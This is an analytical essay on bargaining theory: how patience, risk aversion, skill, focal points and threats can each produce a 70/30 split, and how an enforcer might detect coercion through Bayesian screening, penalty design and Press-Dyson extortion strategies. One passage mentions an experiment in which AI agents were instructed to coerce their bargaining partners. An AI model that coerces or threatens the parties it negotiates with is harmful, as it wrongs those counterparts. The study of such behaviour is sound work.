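When offers are infrequent, the side that goes first has an advantage, because the other side must wait to make a counteroffer and loses value by waiting. With rates of 3% and 7% a day and one offer a day, A gets 71 by going first and 69 by going second. With one offer every ten days, A gets 80 by going first and 59 by going second. Two equally impatient parties would also settle at 70/30 if A went first and each round of delay destroyed 57% of the deal's value.

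These results assume that delay costs each side a percentage of what it will receive. Some costs, such as lawyers' fees, are the same whatever the deal. Rubinstein proved that if each side pays a fixed amount per round, a first mover with the lower cost takes everything. Suppose A goes first and each round costs B 1.00. A gets all 100 if a round costs it 0.90, but only 1 if a round costs it 1.10. A lopsided deal could therefore come from a tiny difference in costs.

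Patience matters less if the parties also fear that an outside event will end the talks. The formula that Binmore and colleagues give for this case adds the risk of breakdown to each side's discount rate. If the risk is 10% a year and a breakdown would leave both with nothing, the rates become 13% and 17%, and A gets only 57.

### Does patience pay in experiments?

Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, created differences in patience by changing when people received their money. All the bargaining took place in one session. Each rejected offer delayed one person's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and had a 25% chance of ending the talks.

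The weekly bargainers had an advantage, as the theory predicts, but the effects averaged less than 3.5% of the sum. About half of all first proposals were equal splits. The experiment may understate the effect of patience in talks where waiting is the main drawback of holding out, because the 25% risk was the same for both sides. For people who value money 1% less for each month of delay, Rubinstein's formula predicts that a weekly bargainer who goes first gets about 1.3 percentage points more than a monthly bargainer who goes first.

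The advantage seems to depend on access to immediate money. When everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment, the difference between weekly and monthly bargainers was no longer significant. Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' patience by standard methods and found almost no significant correlation with how they had bargained. An enforcer who put estimates of each party's patience into the formula would probably predict the split badly.

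AI agents respond more strongly to differences in patience. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts after learning both sides' discount factors. Those factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. A company can instruct its agent to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is, so its actual patience may not explain the deal.

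### Risk aversion

A party that dislikes risk will usually accept less in order to avoid losing the deal. Suppose A values money in proportion to its amount and B values it by its square root, so that each extra pound is worth less to B than the last. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, the Nash solution maximises

x × √(100 − x).

If A and B are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their utilities. When A is risk neutral and B's utility is the square root of money, that product is x√(100 − x), where x is A's share. It is largest when x is twice B's share, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. To reach 70/30, B's utility would have to be money raised to the power 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone with that utility would accept a certain 20 in place of a 50% chance of 100, which is strong risk aversion unless the sum is large relative to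 B's wealth.

This effect arises only when talks might break down. If the parties only dislike waiting, the utilities in the model describe how they trade money against time, and their attitude to gambles does not affect the split. Risk aversion can also be an advantage. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that this can happen when the agreement itself is a gamble that might leave a party worse off than no deal. For example, if A wants B to join a venture that could lose money, A has to offer better terms if B is more cautious.

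In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) ran three experiments that supported both predictions. For the sums they used, though, risk aversion may have had less effect than focal points, the conspicuous solutions that people expect each other to choose.

Risk aversion also makes a threat more powerful. Suppose the square-root bargainer B would have 20 if talks failed, and A would have nothing. Under the solution that Chiappori and colleagues give for this utility, B gets 55.6. If A makes a threat that would cost A nothing to carry out and would wipe out B's 20, B gets only 33.3. An enforcer who assumed that B valued money in proportion to its amount would correctly infer a threat but would put its net harm at 53, when the true figure is 20.

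### Skill and bargaining weights

Before Nash assumed equal skill, as Binmore and colleagues recount, economists tended to attribute whatever they could not explain about a deal to "bargaining ability". The weighted Nash solution makes room for it again. If A's bargaining weight is w, A gets

dA + w × (y − dA − dB),

which is A's disagreement payoff plus a fraction w of the joint gain. A weight of 0.7 gives 70/30 when both disagreement payoffs are zero.

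Patience and risk aversion lead to the same formula. If A receives x out of 100, a 70/30 split maximises x⁷ × (100 − x)³. Three different assumptions lead to this expression: discount rates of 3% for A and 7% for B, a utility for B equal to money raised to the power 3/7, or a bargaining weight of 0.7 for A. As long as failed talks would leave both sides with nothing, all three predict 70/30 for any sum, so observing more splits would not distinguish them.

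Chiappori and colleagues list studies of wages, households, joint ventures and trade policy that use Nash's solution or its weighted version, usually to stand in for a negotiation whose details nobody can observe. To estimate a weight, a researcher can assume disagreement payoffs and calculate what fraction of the joint gain each side received. That fraction reflects differences in patience, skill, information and custom, as well as any mistake about the disagreement payoffs. If A and B are evenly matched and A's threat sets the disagreement payoffs at (−5, −45), a researcher who assumes (0, 0) will conclude that A has a weight of 0.7 and may mistake the effect of the threat for skill.

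A coercer could claim that it got its share by driving a hard bargain, and no split can refute that claim. An enforcer should be reluctant to accept bargaining weight as an explanation unless the party claiming it can point to a source, such as cheap credit.

Skill can affect the split. Liang and Xu found that a weaker OpenAI model got a smaller share than a stronger one in the same role. One simple skill is making an ambitious opening offer. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, studied seven kinds of real negotiation, including used-car sales, insurance claims, trade tariffs and auto-rickshaw fares. Bargainers favoured offers halfway between the previous two, and the other side was more likely to accept such offers. If A opens by demanding 95 out of 100 and B responds by offering A 45, the halfway point gives A 70 and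 B 30. B may feel that the two have met in the middle, although A's demand was much further from an equal split than B's offer.

### Fairness and focal points

An equal division of the sum is the most obvious focal point. *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) notes that many early experiments ended in equal splits. The appeal of an equal split seems to depend on its being exactly equal. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Güth and colleagues in which people could demand either 85% of the money or one alternative share. People demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%.

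The pull toward an equal split also weakens when that split would cost somebody money. In Anbarci and Feltovich's own experiment, only 5% to 8% of agreements in such cases were equal. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) found in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* that people made less generous offers, and accepted unfair ones more often, when they knew less.

The norm that can hide a modest threat also hides modest differences in patience and skill, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A 70/30 split among people who know the sum therefore suggests that something strong enough to overcome the norm influenced the outcome.

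Fairness can also produce a lopsided split, because people may disagree about what should be equal. Camerer and colleagues describe experiments by Roth and others in which people divided points that were worth more money to one person than to the other. Between 10% and 20% of the talks failed, apparently because the two sides favoured different focal points. If each point is worth 3 to A and 7 to B, equal earnings require A to get 70 of the 100 points. An enforcer who counted the points would see A getting 20 more than an equal split, even if both parties considered the deal fair.

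### Delay as a lever

In Rubinstein's model, A's patience is valuable because A can refuse an offer and wait, which hurts B more than A. A doesn't need to commit to this in advance or announce it. A can also make waiting worse for B. Suppose both sides have a discount rate of 3%, and A then persuades B's bank to withdraw a loan, so that B must borrow at 7%. The split moves from 50/50 to 70/30 in A's favor. An enforcer who checked borrowing costs during the talks would find that they fully explained the deal, and would miss that A had raised B's.

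Patience also makes other threats more valuable. Under the weighted formula, a threat that would reduce A's payoff by c and B's by h if carried out is worth w × h − (1 − w) × c to A. The threat behind (−5, −45) is worth 20 to A when the parties are equally patient. With discount rates of 3% for A and 7% for B, A's weight is 0.7 and the same threat is worth 30. A would get 70 without the threat and all 100 with it.

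A more patient party needs a smaller threat to reach a given split. If A and B are dividing 100 and their discount rates are 4% and 6%, A gets 60 without a threat. A can get 70 with a threat that, if carried out, would harm B by about 17 and A not at all. An enforcer who saw the 70 and ignored patience would infer a net harm of 40.

The calculation assumes that A is committed to doing the harm throughout the talks. If A can instead choose whether to do it, Rubinstein's model can have many equilibria, as Busch and Wen found in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995).

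### Is it coercion to exploit desperation?

Suppose B needs money for an operation next week, and A, who knows this, offers B 30 out of 100 and waits. One view is that A has not coerced B, because A did not cause the illness, B has no right to better terms, and B is better off with 30 than with nothing. On Alan Wertheimer's account, A's proposal does not meet the first condition for coercion, because refusing it would not leave B worse off than B ought to be. A practical argument for the same view is that if an enforcer punished people for driving hard bargains with the desperate, some people would stop dealing with the desperate at all.

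The argument for the opposite answer is that B, like a victim of a threat, has no reasonable choice, and A knows it. Lovett's objection to asymmetries of power applies whether or not A created the asymmetry. A may also gain nothing from the delay except the pressure it puts on B. A is then stalling because the delay is unwelcome to B, which is close to what Grant Lamond thinks is distinctively wrong with coercive threats.

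The first answer seems the better rule for an enforcer whose mandate covers threats, because the second would extend that mandate to many ordinary deals with people in a hurry. But as with David Zimmerman's islanders, the reference point should leave out any need that A created. If A arranged for the bank to withdraw B's loan, the reference split should use B's original discount rate of 3%, and A's excess is 20. If B's rate was always 7%, the reference split is 70/30 and there is no excess, even though B may be just as desperate as in the first case.

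### Causes of a 70/30 split

The table gives the value each cause would need in order to produce a 70/30 split. Apart from the cause in each row, it assumes that the parties are alike, offers alternate quickly, and failed talks would leave both with nothing.

| Cause | What would give A 70 and B 30 |
|---|---|
| Threat by A | A net harm of 40, as at (−5, −45) |
| A's outside option | An option worth 70, under the outside option principle |
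| Patience | A discount rate for B 2.33 times A's, such as 7% and 3% |
| Going first, with slow offers | A loss of 57% of the deal's value per round for both sides |
| B's risk aversion | A utility for B of money to the power 0.43 (the square root gives 66.7/33.3) |
| Skill, or anything else in the bargaining weight | A weight of 0.7 for A |
| Splitting the difference between opening offers | An opening demand of 95 by A and an offer of 45 to A by B |
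| A norm of equal value | Units worth 3 each to A and 7 each to B |
| Patience and a threat together | Discount rates of 4% for A and 6% for B, and a threat that would cost B 17 and A nothing |

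## How much should a lopsided split raise suspicion of a threat?

Any of these causes can give A 70 out of 100, so a 70/30 split can't prove that A made a threat, though it can make a threat more probable. To work out how much more probable, an enforcer needs to know how common coercion is among deals of this kind and how much more often coerced deals end in 70/30 than uncoerced ones.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of coercion are the probability that somebody coerced the deal divided by the probability that nobody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of the use of probability in trials, gives the rule as

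posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that a deal was coerced, before and after the enforcer sees the split. The likelihood ratio is how often coerced deals end in the observed split, divided by how often uncoerced deals do.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A's share averages 50 in uncoerced deals and 65 in coerced ones. Under Nash's formula, an average gain of 15 would take threats with an average net harm of 30. Suppose also that 5% of deals are coerced, so the prior odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Within each group, shares follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation s, which measures how far they typically fall from the average. The likelihood ratio for a share of x is then

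e^{[(x − 50)² − (x − 65)²] / 2s²}.

For a share of 70, the exponent is (400 − 25) / 2s², or 187.5/s².

| Standard deviation | Likelihood ratio for a share of 70 | Posterior odds | Probability of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,808 | 95 | 99% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.34 | 26% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 8% |

The same split is close to proof of a threat in the first row but very weak evidence of one in the last, entirely because the rows differ in how much uncoerced deals vary. That variation can come from outside options, patience, risk aversion or skill. With a standard deviation of 20, even a deal that gave A all 100 would raise the probability of coercion only to 21%.

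In the middle row, about seven of every 1,000 deals would end within half a point of 70, and fewer than two of those seven would be coerced. A share of 70 is 6.5 times as common among coerced deals as among uncoerced ones, so an enforcer who committed the base-rate fallacy and ignored how rare coerced deals are would put the probability of coercion at 87%. The correct probability would be 6% if only 1% of all deals were coerced, and 62% if 20% were.

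### Where the numbers could come from

Hospital purchases of coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold arteries open, give one example of how much bargaining splits vary in practice. In *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, Grennan (2014) studied what 96 American hospitals paid for stents. Hospitals paid quite different prices for the same stent. Grennan estimates how much value each stent added for each hospital and what fraction of that value the manufacturer captured. For most of the stents, that fraction varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 to 10 percentage points.

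The illustrative probability falls from 99% to 26% over that range, which applies to a single product in a single month. An enforcer who pooled deals from several industries would probably find a wider spread. The enforcer could also misjudge the average split. The manufacturers captured only 31% to 36% of the added value on average, so an enforcer who expected equal splits would have suspected nearly every hospital.

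The base rate is harder to find, because nobody keeps a register of threats that worked. Experiments don't supply it either. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, instructed AI agents to use coercion, so the frequency of threats there is weak evidence of how often agents would make them unprompted. An enforcer can do the calculation with several base rates and see whether its decision changes. With a standard deviation of 5, a share of 70 points strongly to coercion even if the base rate is 1%. With a standard deviation of 10, the answer depends mostly on the base rate, which the enforcer has guessed.

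### Why more deals between the same pair may not help

Ten deals would be much stronger evidence than one if each varied independently of the others, because the chance variations would mostly cancel out. Suppose the standard deviation is 10, A either coerces B in every deal or never does, and A's share averages 70 over ten deals. Under independence, the probability of coercion would rise from 26% to more than 99.9999%.

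But A's patience and outside options persist from one deal to the next. If A can borrow more cheaply than B this year, it probably could last year too. That advantage shifts all ten deals in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't remove the shift.

Treating related events as independent has led to a wrongful conviction. When Sally Clark stood trial in Britain for murdering her two baby sons, a paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. *Legal Probabilism* explains that squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, but a genetic or environmental factor could have put both children at risk. An appeal court eventually reversed the conviction.

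In Grennan's data, 65% of the variation in relative bargaining ability was persistent. Of the total, 29% was specific to the firm, meaning a hospital or manufacturer did consistently well or badly with all its partners, and 36% was specific to the pair. The remaining 35% came from changes over time within a pair. If the variance in A's shares had the same breakdown, which is only a rough assumption, 65% of it would never average out. Ten deals averaging 70 would then raise the probability of coercion to 45%, and no number of deals with that average could raise it above 49%.

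Comparing A's deals with B to A's deals with others would remove the firm-specific part of bargaining ability, but the effect of a threat aimed only at B would remain and look like pair-specific ability. Grennan's measure of bargaining ability, like any estimated bargaining weight, would include that effect.

Pairing also affects outcomes when individuals negotiate. *On the Relative Importance of Individual-Level Characteristics and Dyadic Interaction Effects* (2018) reports an experiment that used twins, because the same two people can't negotiate twice without remembering the first time. Participants negotiated with a series of partners while their twins negotiated with the partners' twins. Who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did.

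An enforcer can't easily correct for negotiating skill by looking at the negotiators' traits. *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes research by Elfenbein and colleagues in which people performed at a similar level from one negotiation to the next. Their scores had little to do with specific personality traits, and intelligence made no significant difference.

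### When should an enforcer act?

An enforcer that acts may accuse an innocent party, and one that does nothing may miss a threat. Let F be the cost of a false accusation, M the cost of a missed threat, and p the probability of coercion. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation and a missed threat are equally bad, the enforcer should act when p is above 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, p must be above 90%.

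"Acting" can mean opening an inquiry or imposing a penalty. A needless inquiry may waste some time and legal fees, while a mistaken penalty punishes somebody for bargaining well. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a needless inquiry, and a mistaken penalty is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the thresholds are 10% for an inquiry and 90% for a penalty. The table gives the share of the split at which A would reach each threshold, with the same averages and base rate as before.

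| Standard deviation | Share that justifies an inquiry (p = 10%) | Share at which coercion is as likely as not (p = 50%) | Share that justifies a penalty (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.7 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| 20 | 77.4 | None | None |

With a standard deviation of 10, an enforcer reviewing 1,000 deals would open about 130 inquiries and find 30 of the 50 coerced deals. If it imposed penalties based on the split alone, it would catch fewer than one coercer in 250. With a standard deviation of 20, no split could justify a penalty.

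Competition authorities use statistical screens in much this way to look for cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a screen rarely provides enough proof of a breach, and authorities more often use one to start an investigation or decide which cases come first. Brazil's authority opened its first investigation based on its screening tool in 2018. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining several screens can reduce false positives. As with repeated deals, this should work best when the screens have different sources of error, since two screens that can't distinguish patience from coercion would flag the same innocent firms.

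An inquiry has more effects than the formula suggests. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analyses when legal cases should continue to the next stage. Continuing cases deters harmful acts because people expect to face a full case, but it also adds expense and discourages harmless acts that might be investigated. Kaplow warns that continuing an investigation can ruin lives and destroy the value of organisations even when the case has no merit. If a public inquiry would alarm a small company's lenders, the right threshold for opening one could be well above 10%.

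### How penalties for lopsided splits change bargaining

The threshold formula also takes people's behaviour as given, which is Kaplow's main objection to standards of proof based on probability. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) argues that the right standard depends on how many harmful acts it would deter and how many harmless ones it would discourage. Bargainers who know that an enforcer penalises lopsided splits will bargain differently, including those who would never have made a threat.

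Suppose A faces an expected fine of 10 whenever its share exceeds 65, and would have got 70 honestly. What happens depends on why A is strong:

- If A is just more patient than B and has nowhere else to go, it does better to take 65 and avoid the fine. B gains 5.
- If A has an outside option worth 70, it will leave rather than accept 65. B can keep A only by offering 80, which is worth 70 to A after the expected fine. The split becomes more lopsided, and B in effect pays the fine.
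- If A has that option and the expected fine is 40, B can't offer enough to keep A. A takes its 70 elsewhere, B gets nothing, and the pair lose the 30 that their deal would have added.

The enforcer's policy also gives B a way to threaten A. Suppose the two are evenly matched and A has done nothing wrong, but B commits to reporting A for coercion if the talks fail. An inquiry would cost A 20 and B 4. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−20, −4), and Nash's formula gives A 42 and B 58. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, a share of 58 is too small to trigger an inquiry, so the enforcer would probably miss a threat that its own policy had made possible. If complainants could receive compensation, B might not need to commit in advance, because it could gain by reporting A.

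Kaplow quotes a similar concern from the US Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, that the expense of handing over evidence pushes defendants to settle even weak claims. An enforcer could reduce the value of B's threat by keeping early inquiries cheap and confidential, or by requiring complainants to offer some evidence besides the split.

A stricter standard of proof can lead to more mistaken findings against innocent people, even though it makes such a finding less likely for each innocent suspect. Kaplow points out that when investigations begin with an observed harm, a stricter standard can weaken deterrence, so that more harm occurs and more innocent people are investigated.

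When penalties deter coercion, a lopsided split is less likely to have resulted from it. If penalties reduced coercion from 5% of deals to 1%, the probability that a share of 70 resulted from coercion would fall from 26% to 6%, assuming a standard deviation of 10. An enforcer that kept its old cutoff would then investigate mostly innocent people.

### Is some redistribution an acceptable price?

A defender of such penalties could reply that these side effects are worth accepting. When a patient A gives up 5 to avoid suspicion, the money goes to B, so nothing is lost. If the weaker party usually needs the money more, the concession may even be welcome. On this view, the policy's only drawbacks are the failed deals and the cost of inquiries, and a large enough reduction in threats would outweigh them.

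The reply has some merit, but a successful threat also moves money from one party to the other without destroying any. A defender of the policy therefore has to justify it by the damage done when threats fail, the resources people spend on making threats credible, or the wrong of coercion itself.

Deterrence also requires the penalty to fall more heavily on people who make threats. A fine that is the same for every share above the cutoff won't deter a patient A who would get 70 anyway, because A will pay it with or without a threat. *Legal Probabilism* reports a broader argument by Dahlman that verdicts based on statistics alone add no incentive to obey the law, because they don't distinguish lawful from unlawful behaviour. This is too strong for splits in general, since threats make high shares more likely.

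The amount innocent parties must pay in fines to deter threats depends on the spread. Suppose the enforcer fines A whenever its share exceeds 62.5, and the fine affects A's share only by deterring threats. Making a threat raises A's share by 15 on average, so to deter it, the fine multiplied by the increase in A's probability of being fined must be at least 15.

| Standard deviation | Chance of a fine without a threat | Chance of a fine with a threat | Fine needed to deter | Average cost to an innocent A per deal |
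|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 69% | 22 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 27% | 55% | 53 | 14 |

With a standard deviation of 5, deterrence costs innocent parties almost nothing. With a standard deviation of 20, the average innocent A pays 14 per deal to prevent threats that would take 15 from each victim, and the example has 19 uncoerced deals for every coerced one. The fines are not wasted if the enforcer spends them well, but few people would consider the redistribution modest.

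Kaplow's general conclusion is that a low standard of proof makes sense when the harmful act is very damaging and easy to deter, and when the low standard would discourage few harmless acts. Threats to cut off a city's water supply during talks over a maintenance contract might meet these conditions. In ordinary commercial haggling, the typical threat is milder and many honest parties drive hard bargains, so an enforcer would have to be much more cautious about penalising anyone for a lopsided split.

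## What further observations can separate threats from other causes?

If A gets 70 out of 100 in deal after deal, an enforcer learns little more than it did from the first deal, because patience and outside options can persist just as a threat can. It learns more when something about the deals changes, because the possible causes of a 70/30 split would then lead to different results.

### Changing the sum

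Suppose the sum rises from 100 to 120 and nothing else changes. If A's threat explains the original split, the disagreement point is still (−5, −45), and Nash's formula gives A (120 − 5 + 45) / 2, or 80, so the two sides share the extra 20 equally. If A is more patient, with a discount rate of 3% against B's 7%, A gets 70% of any sum, so A's share rises to 84. If A has an outside option worth 70, an equal split would give A only 60, so B must still offer 70 and keeps all of the extra 20.

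| Source of A's advantage | Split of 100 | Split of 120 | Split of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with a net harm of 40 | 70/30 | 80/40 | 120/80 |
| Lawful inside option worth 40 | 70/30 | 80/40 | 120/80 |
| Patience, or a bargaining weight of 0.7 | 70/30 | 84/36 | 140/60 |
| Threat with a net harm of 40% of the sum | 70/30 | 84/36 | 140/60 |
| Outside option worth 70 | 70/30 | 70/50 | 100/100 |
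| Binding promise never to accept less than 70 | 70/30 | 70/50 | 100/100 |

The test distinguishes between the ways an advantage can work, but it can't show whether the advantage is legitimate. A fixed threat and a lawful inside option give the same results at every sum. Patience and a threat that grows with the sum, such as a threat to destroy the goods that the parties are trading, are also indistinguishable from each other.

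If the sum changes only slightly, the enforcer also needs many deals to tell a fixed threat from patience. Suppose chance moves A's share in each deal by a standard deviation of 10, and the enforcer wants at most a 5% risk of mistaking either explanation for the other. It would need about 135 deals over 100 and another 135 over 120. If the sum doubled to 200 instead, six deals of each size would be enough.

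The weak responses to disagreement payoffs in experiments are less of a problem here than they were for the backward calculation. If people respond to a threat only 68% as strongly as Nash's formula predicts, A gets 63.6 out of 100 and 73.6 out of 120, so the two sides still share the extra 20 equally.

More seriously, the predictions assume that both sides value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose nobody has threatened B, but B needs the first 30 pounds for rent and values each of them 2⅓ times as much as any later pound. A share of 30 is then worth 70 to B, and a share of 40 is worth 80. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution gives A 70 and B 30 from the smaller sum, and A 80 and B 40 from the larger one, exactly as if A had made a fixed threat. This is a simple case of Chambers and Echenique's result on shares that rise together.

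### What the smallest deals reveal

Deals over small sums can help distinguish a threat from an inside option. Chiappori and colleagues point out that at the smallest sum on which the parties would agree, neither side gains from the deal, so each side's share is worth the same to it as disagreement. If both value money in proportion to its amount, that smallest sum is dA + dB, while the split of a larger sum gives dA − dB.

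Suppose the parties divide 100 into 70/30 but stop reaching deals when the sum falls below 40. Then dA + dB and dA − dB are both 40, so the disagreement point is (40, 0), and B expected no loss if the talks failed. If they instead agree on how to divide a sum of 10, an inside option worth 40 to A can't be the whole explanation, because A would prefer it to the entire sum. Here dA + dB is at most 10 and dA − dB is still 40, so dB is at most −15, which means B must have expected to lose at least 15 if the talks failed.

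This inference requires that A and B have equal bargaining weights and that their disagreement payoffs do not change with the sum. If A were patient and had no threat, A would also agree to divide 10, but would take 7 and leave B 3. With the fixed threat, A would take all 10 and might ask B for more.

### Exclusion restrictions

Without any restrictions, every pattern of splits fits some set of disagreement points. Chiappori and colleagues make Nash bargaining testable with two assumptions:

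- The disagreement payoffs do not depend on the sum at stake.
- Each party has at least one characteristic or circumstance that affects only its own payoffs, whether the talks succeed or fail.

Economists call assumptions like these exclusion restrictions, because they rule out an effect that a variable might otherwise have. The first assumption implies that both parties must gain when the sum rises. In a change from 70/30 to 70/50, only one party gains, so an enforcer who saw it would know that the parties were not following the Nash solution with fixed disagreement payoffs.

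The second assumption leads to a differential equation for how the shares respond to the sum and to each party's circumstances. Suppose B's disagreement payoff rises by 10. Under Nash's formula, A's share falls by 5, and the sum would have to rise by 10 to restore it. Under the equation, this compensating rise should depend only on B's share and circumstances, not on A's circumstances, because A's share is restored and nothing else about A's position has changed. If the compensating rise were 10 when A was rich and 15 when A was poor, with B's share and circumstances the same, the parties could not be Nash bargainers of this restricted kind. The same check applies with the parties reversed.

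Chiappori and colleagues work through a case in which each party receives a fraction of the sum, and that fraction does not depend on how large the sum is. The ratio of the two shares must then be the product of two factors, one that depends on A's circumstances and one that depends on B's. In their statistical model, an economist only has to test whether the coefficient on the interaction between the two sets of circumstances is zero.

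Passing these tests does not reveal the disagreement payoffs. To recover them, Chiappori and colleagues need a variable for each party that changes what it would get if the talks failed but not how much it values an agreed share. A payment that a party receives only if there is no deal would qualify. Because the payment leaves the party's preferences unchanged, the economist can infer how steeply its utility rises with money from how the split changes as the payment varies. With enough such variation, the economist can recover both parties' utilities and disagreement payoffs, apart from the arbitrary units and zero point of utility. The method also works when bargainers differ in unobserved ways, if those differences are unrelated to the variables that affect only one party.

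Coercion can violate both of the original assumptions. A threat that grows with the sum violates the first. The enforcer would violate the second by treating A's ability to carry out the threat behind (−5, −45) as a circumstance of one party, because that ability changes what both sides would get if talks failed. The ability could serve as a variable that affects only B if carrying out the threat would not lower A's own payoff.

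### Tests for a short list of deals

Chiappori and colleagues' conditions describe smooth responses, which an enforcer can't measure from a dozen deals. Revealed-preference tests are designed for short lists of deals like this. They check whether any utility functions, within broad limits, could have produced the recorded choices.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, developed tests of this kind for pairs who decide together what to consume. The main version requires the observer to know what each person would have consumed without an agreement. Its exact conditions are hard to check because they are nonlinear in the unknowns, so Cherchye and colleagues also provide a necessary condition and a sufficient condition that are easier to compute. They applied the tests to a laboratory experiment. Another version does not require the disagreement outcomes,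 which household surveys often omit.

*On refutability of the Nash bargaining solution* (Carvajal and González, 2014) provides tests of the solution under several hypotheses about how disagreement payoffs behave. An enforcer could use the same approach to compare the hypothesis that A's and B's disagreement payoffs never changed with the hypothesis that they changed on the day A acquired a way to harm B. If the record contradicts the first hypothesis but fits the second, A's new power is a plausible explanation, although anything else that changed that day could be responsible.

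### Events that change one cause at a time

In practice, an enforcer would look for an event that removes one party's power to harm the other and leaves their alternatives and patience unchanged. It could also look for events that remove a different advantage. The table shows the predicted split after each event, assuming A's 70/30 deal had only one cause.

| Cause of the 70/30 split | A loses the power to harm B | A's borrowing costs rise to match B's | A's other buyer withdraws |
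|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 50/50 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Patience | 70/30 | 50/50 | 70/30 |
| Outside option | 70/30 | 70/30 | 50/50 |

The enforcer can seldom rerun a negotiation without the threat, so it has to compare deals from before and after something removes the threat. Suppose A installed B's computer system and kept remote access that could shut it down. Every month the two divide 100, and A's share averages 70. A security update then removes the access, as both sides know, and A's average share falls to 58. Market conditions may have changed at the same time, so the enforcer also looks at A's similar deals with C, whose system A could never shut down. A's average share in those deals fell from 60 to 57 over the same period. If market conditions affected both relationships equally, the loss of access accounts for 9 of the 12 that A lost in its deals with B.

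Under Nash's formula, a change of 9 corresponds to a net harm of 18. If the parties respond only 68% as strongly as the formula predicts, the net harm is about 26. Before the update, A got 20 more than an equal split. The access accounts for 9 of this and market conditions for 3. The enforcer must explain the remaining 8 by patience or something else.

This comparison can work where collecting more deals fails, because a lasting advantage affects A's share both before and after the update and so cancels out. If A's share again has a standard deviation of 10 and 65% of the variance is persistent, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 5.9. With seven deals in each of the four groups (B before and after, and C before and after), the estimate of 9 would be about twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously.

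If carrying out the threat would cost A nothing, removing it should never leave B worse off, and this does not depend on Nash's solution. Van Damme and Lang note that all the major bargaining solutions satisfy disagreement point monotonicity, which means that when a party's disagreement payoff rises, the agreement moves in its favour or stays where it is. Removing a costless threat raises only B's disagreement payoff.

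But both sides need to know about the event. If A secretly lost its access and B still feared a shutdown, the split would stay at 70/30. An enforcer who learned of the loss from A's files could wrongly conclude that the access had never mattered.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The event that protects B may also give it a new alternative, as when B replaces the whole system and can now buy from A's competitors. A may find another way to harm B, which would hide the effect of losing the first. The parties may also keep the old deal out of habit. Even a clear fall in A's share shows only that A's power had influenced the deal, since B may have made concessions out of fear without A ever mentioning the access. If a government banned strikes and wages then fell, the same calculation would show that the power to strike had raised wages, but not that the union had done anything wrong.

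### Extortion in repeated play

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, an enforcer may be able to observe how each responds to the other's behaviour. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1, known as the punishment payoff, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

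Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix the relationship between the two average scores. An extortioner using a factor of 3 ensures that, over a long match,

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1),

whatever the victim does. The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. If A is the extortioner and B the victim, one version works as follows.

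| Previous round | A's gain over 1 | B's gain over 1 | A's gain minus 3 × B's gain | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is A's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the fourth column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. The fourth column divided by 26 is therefore the average change in A's cooperation after each outcome. Over a long match, these changes must average zero because A can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, so A's average gain is three times B's. B can influence how often each outcome occurs but can't change this relationship.

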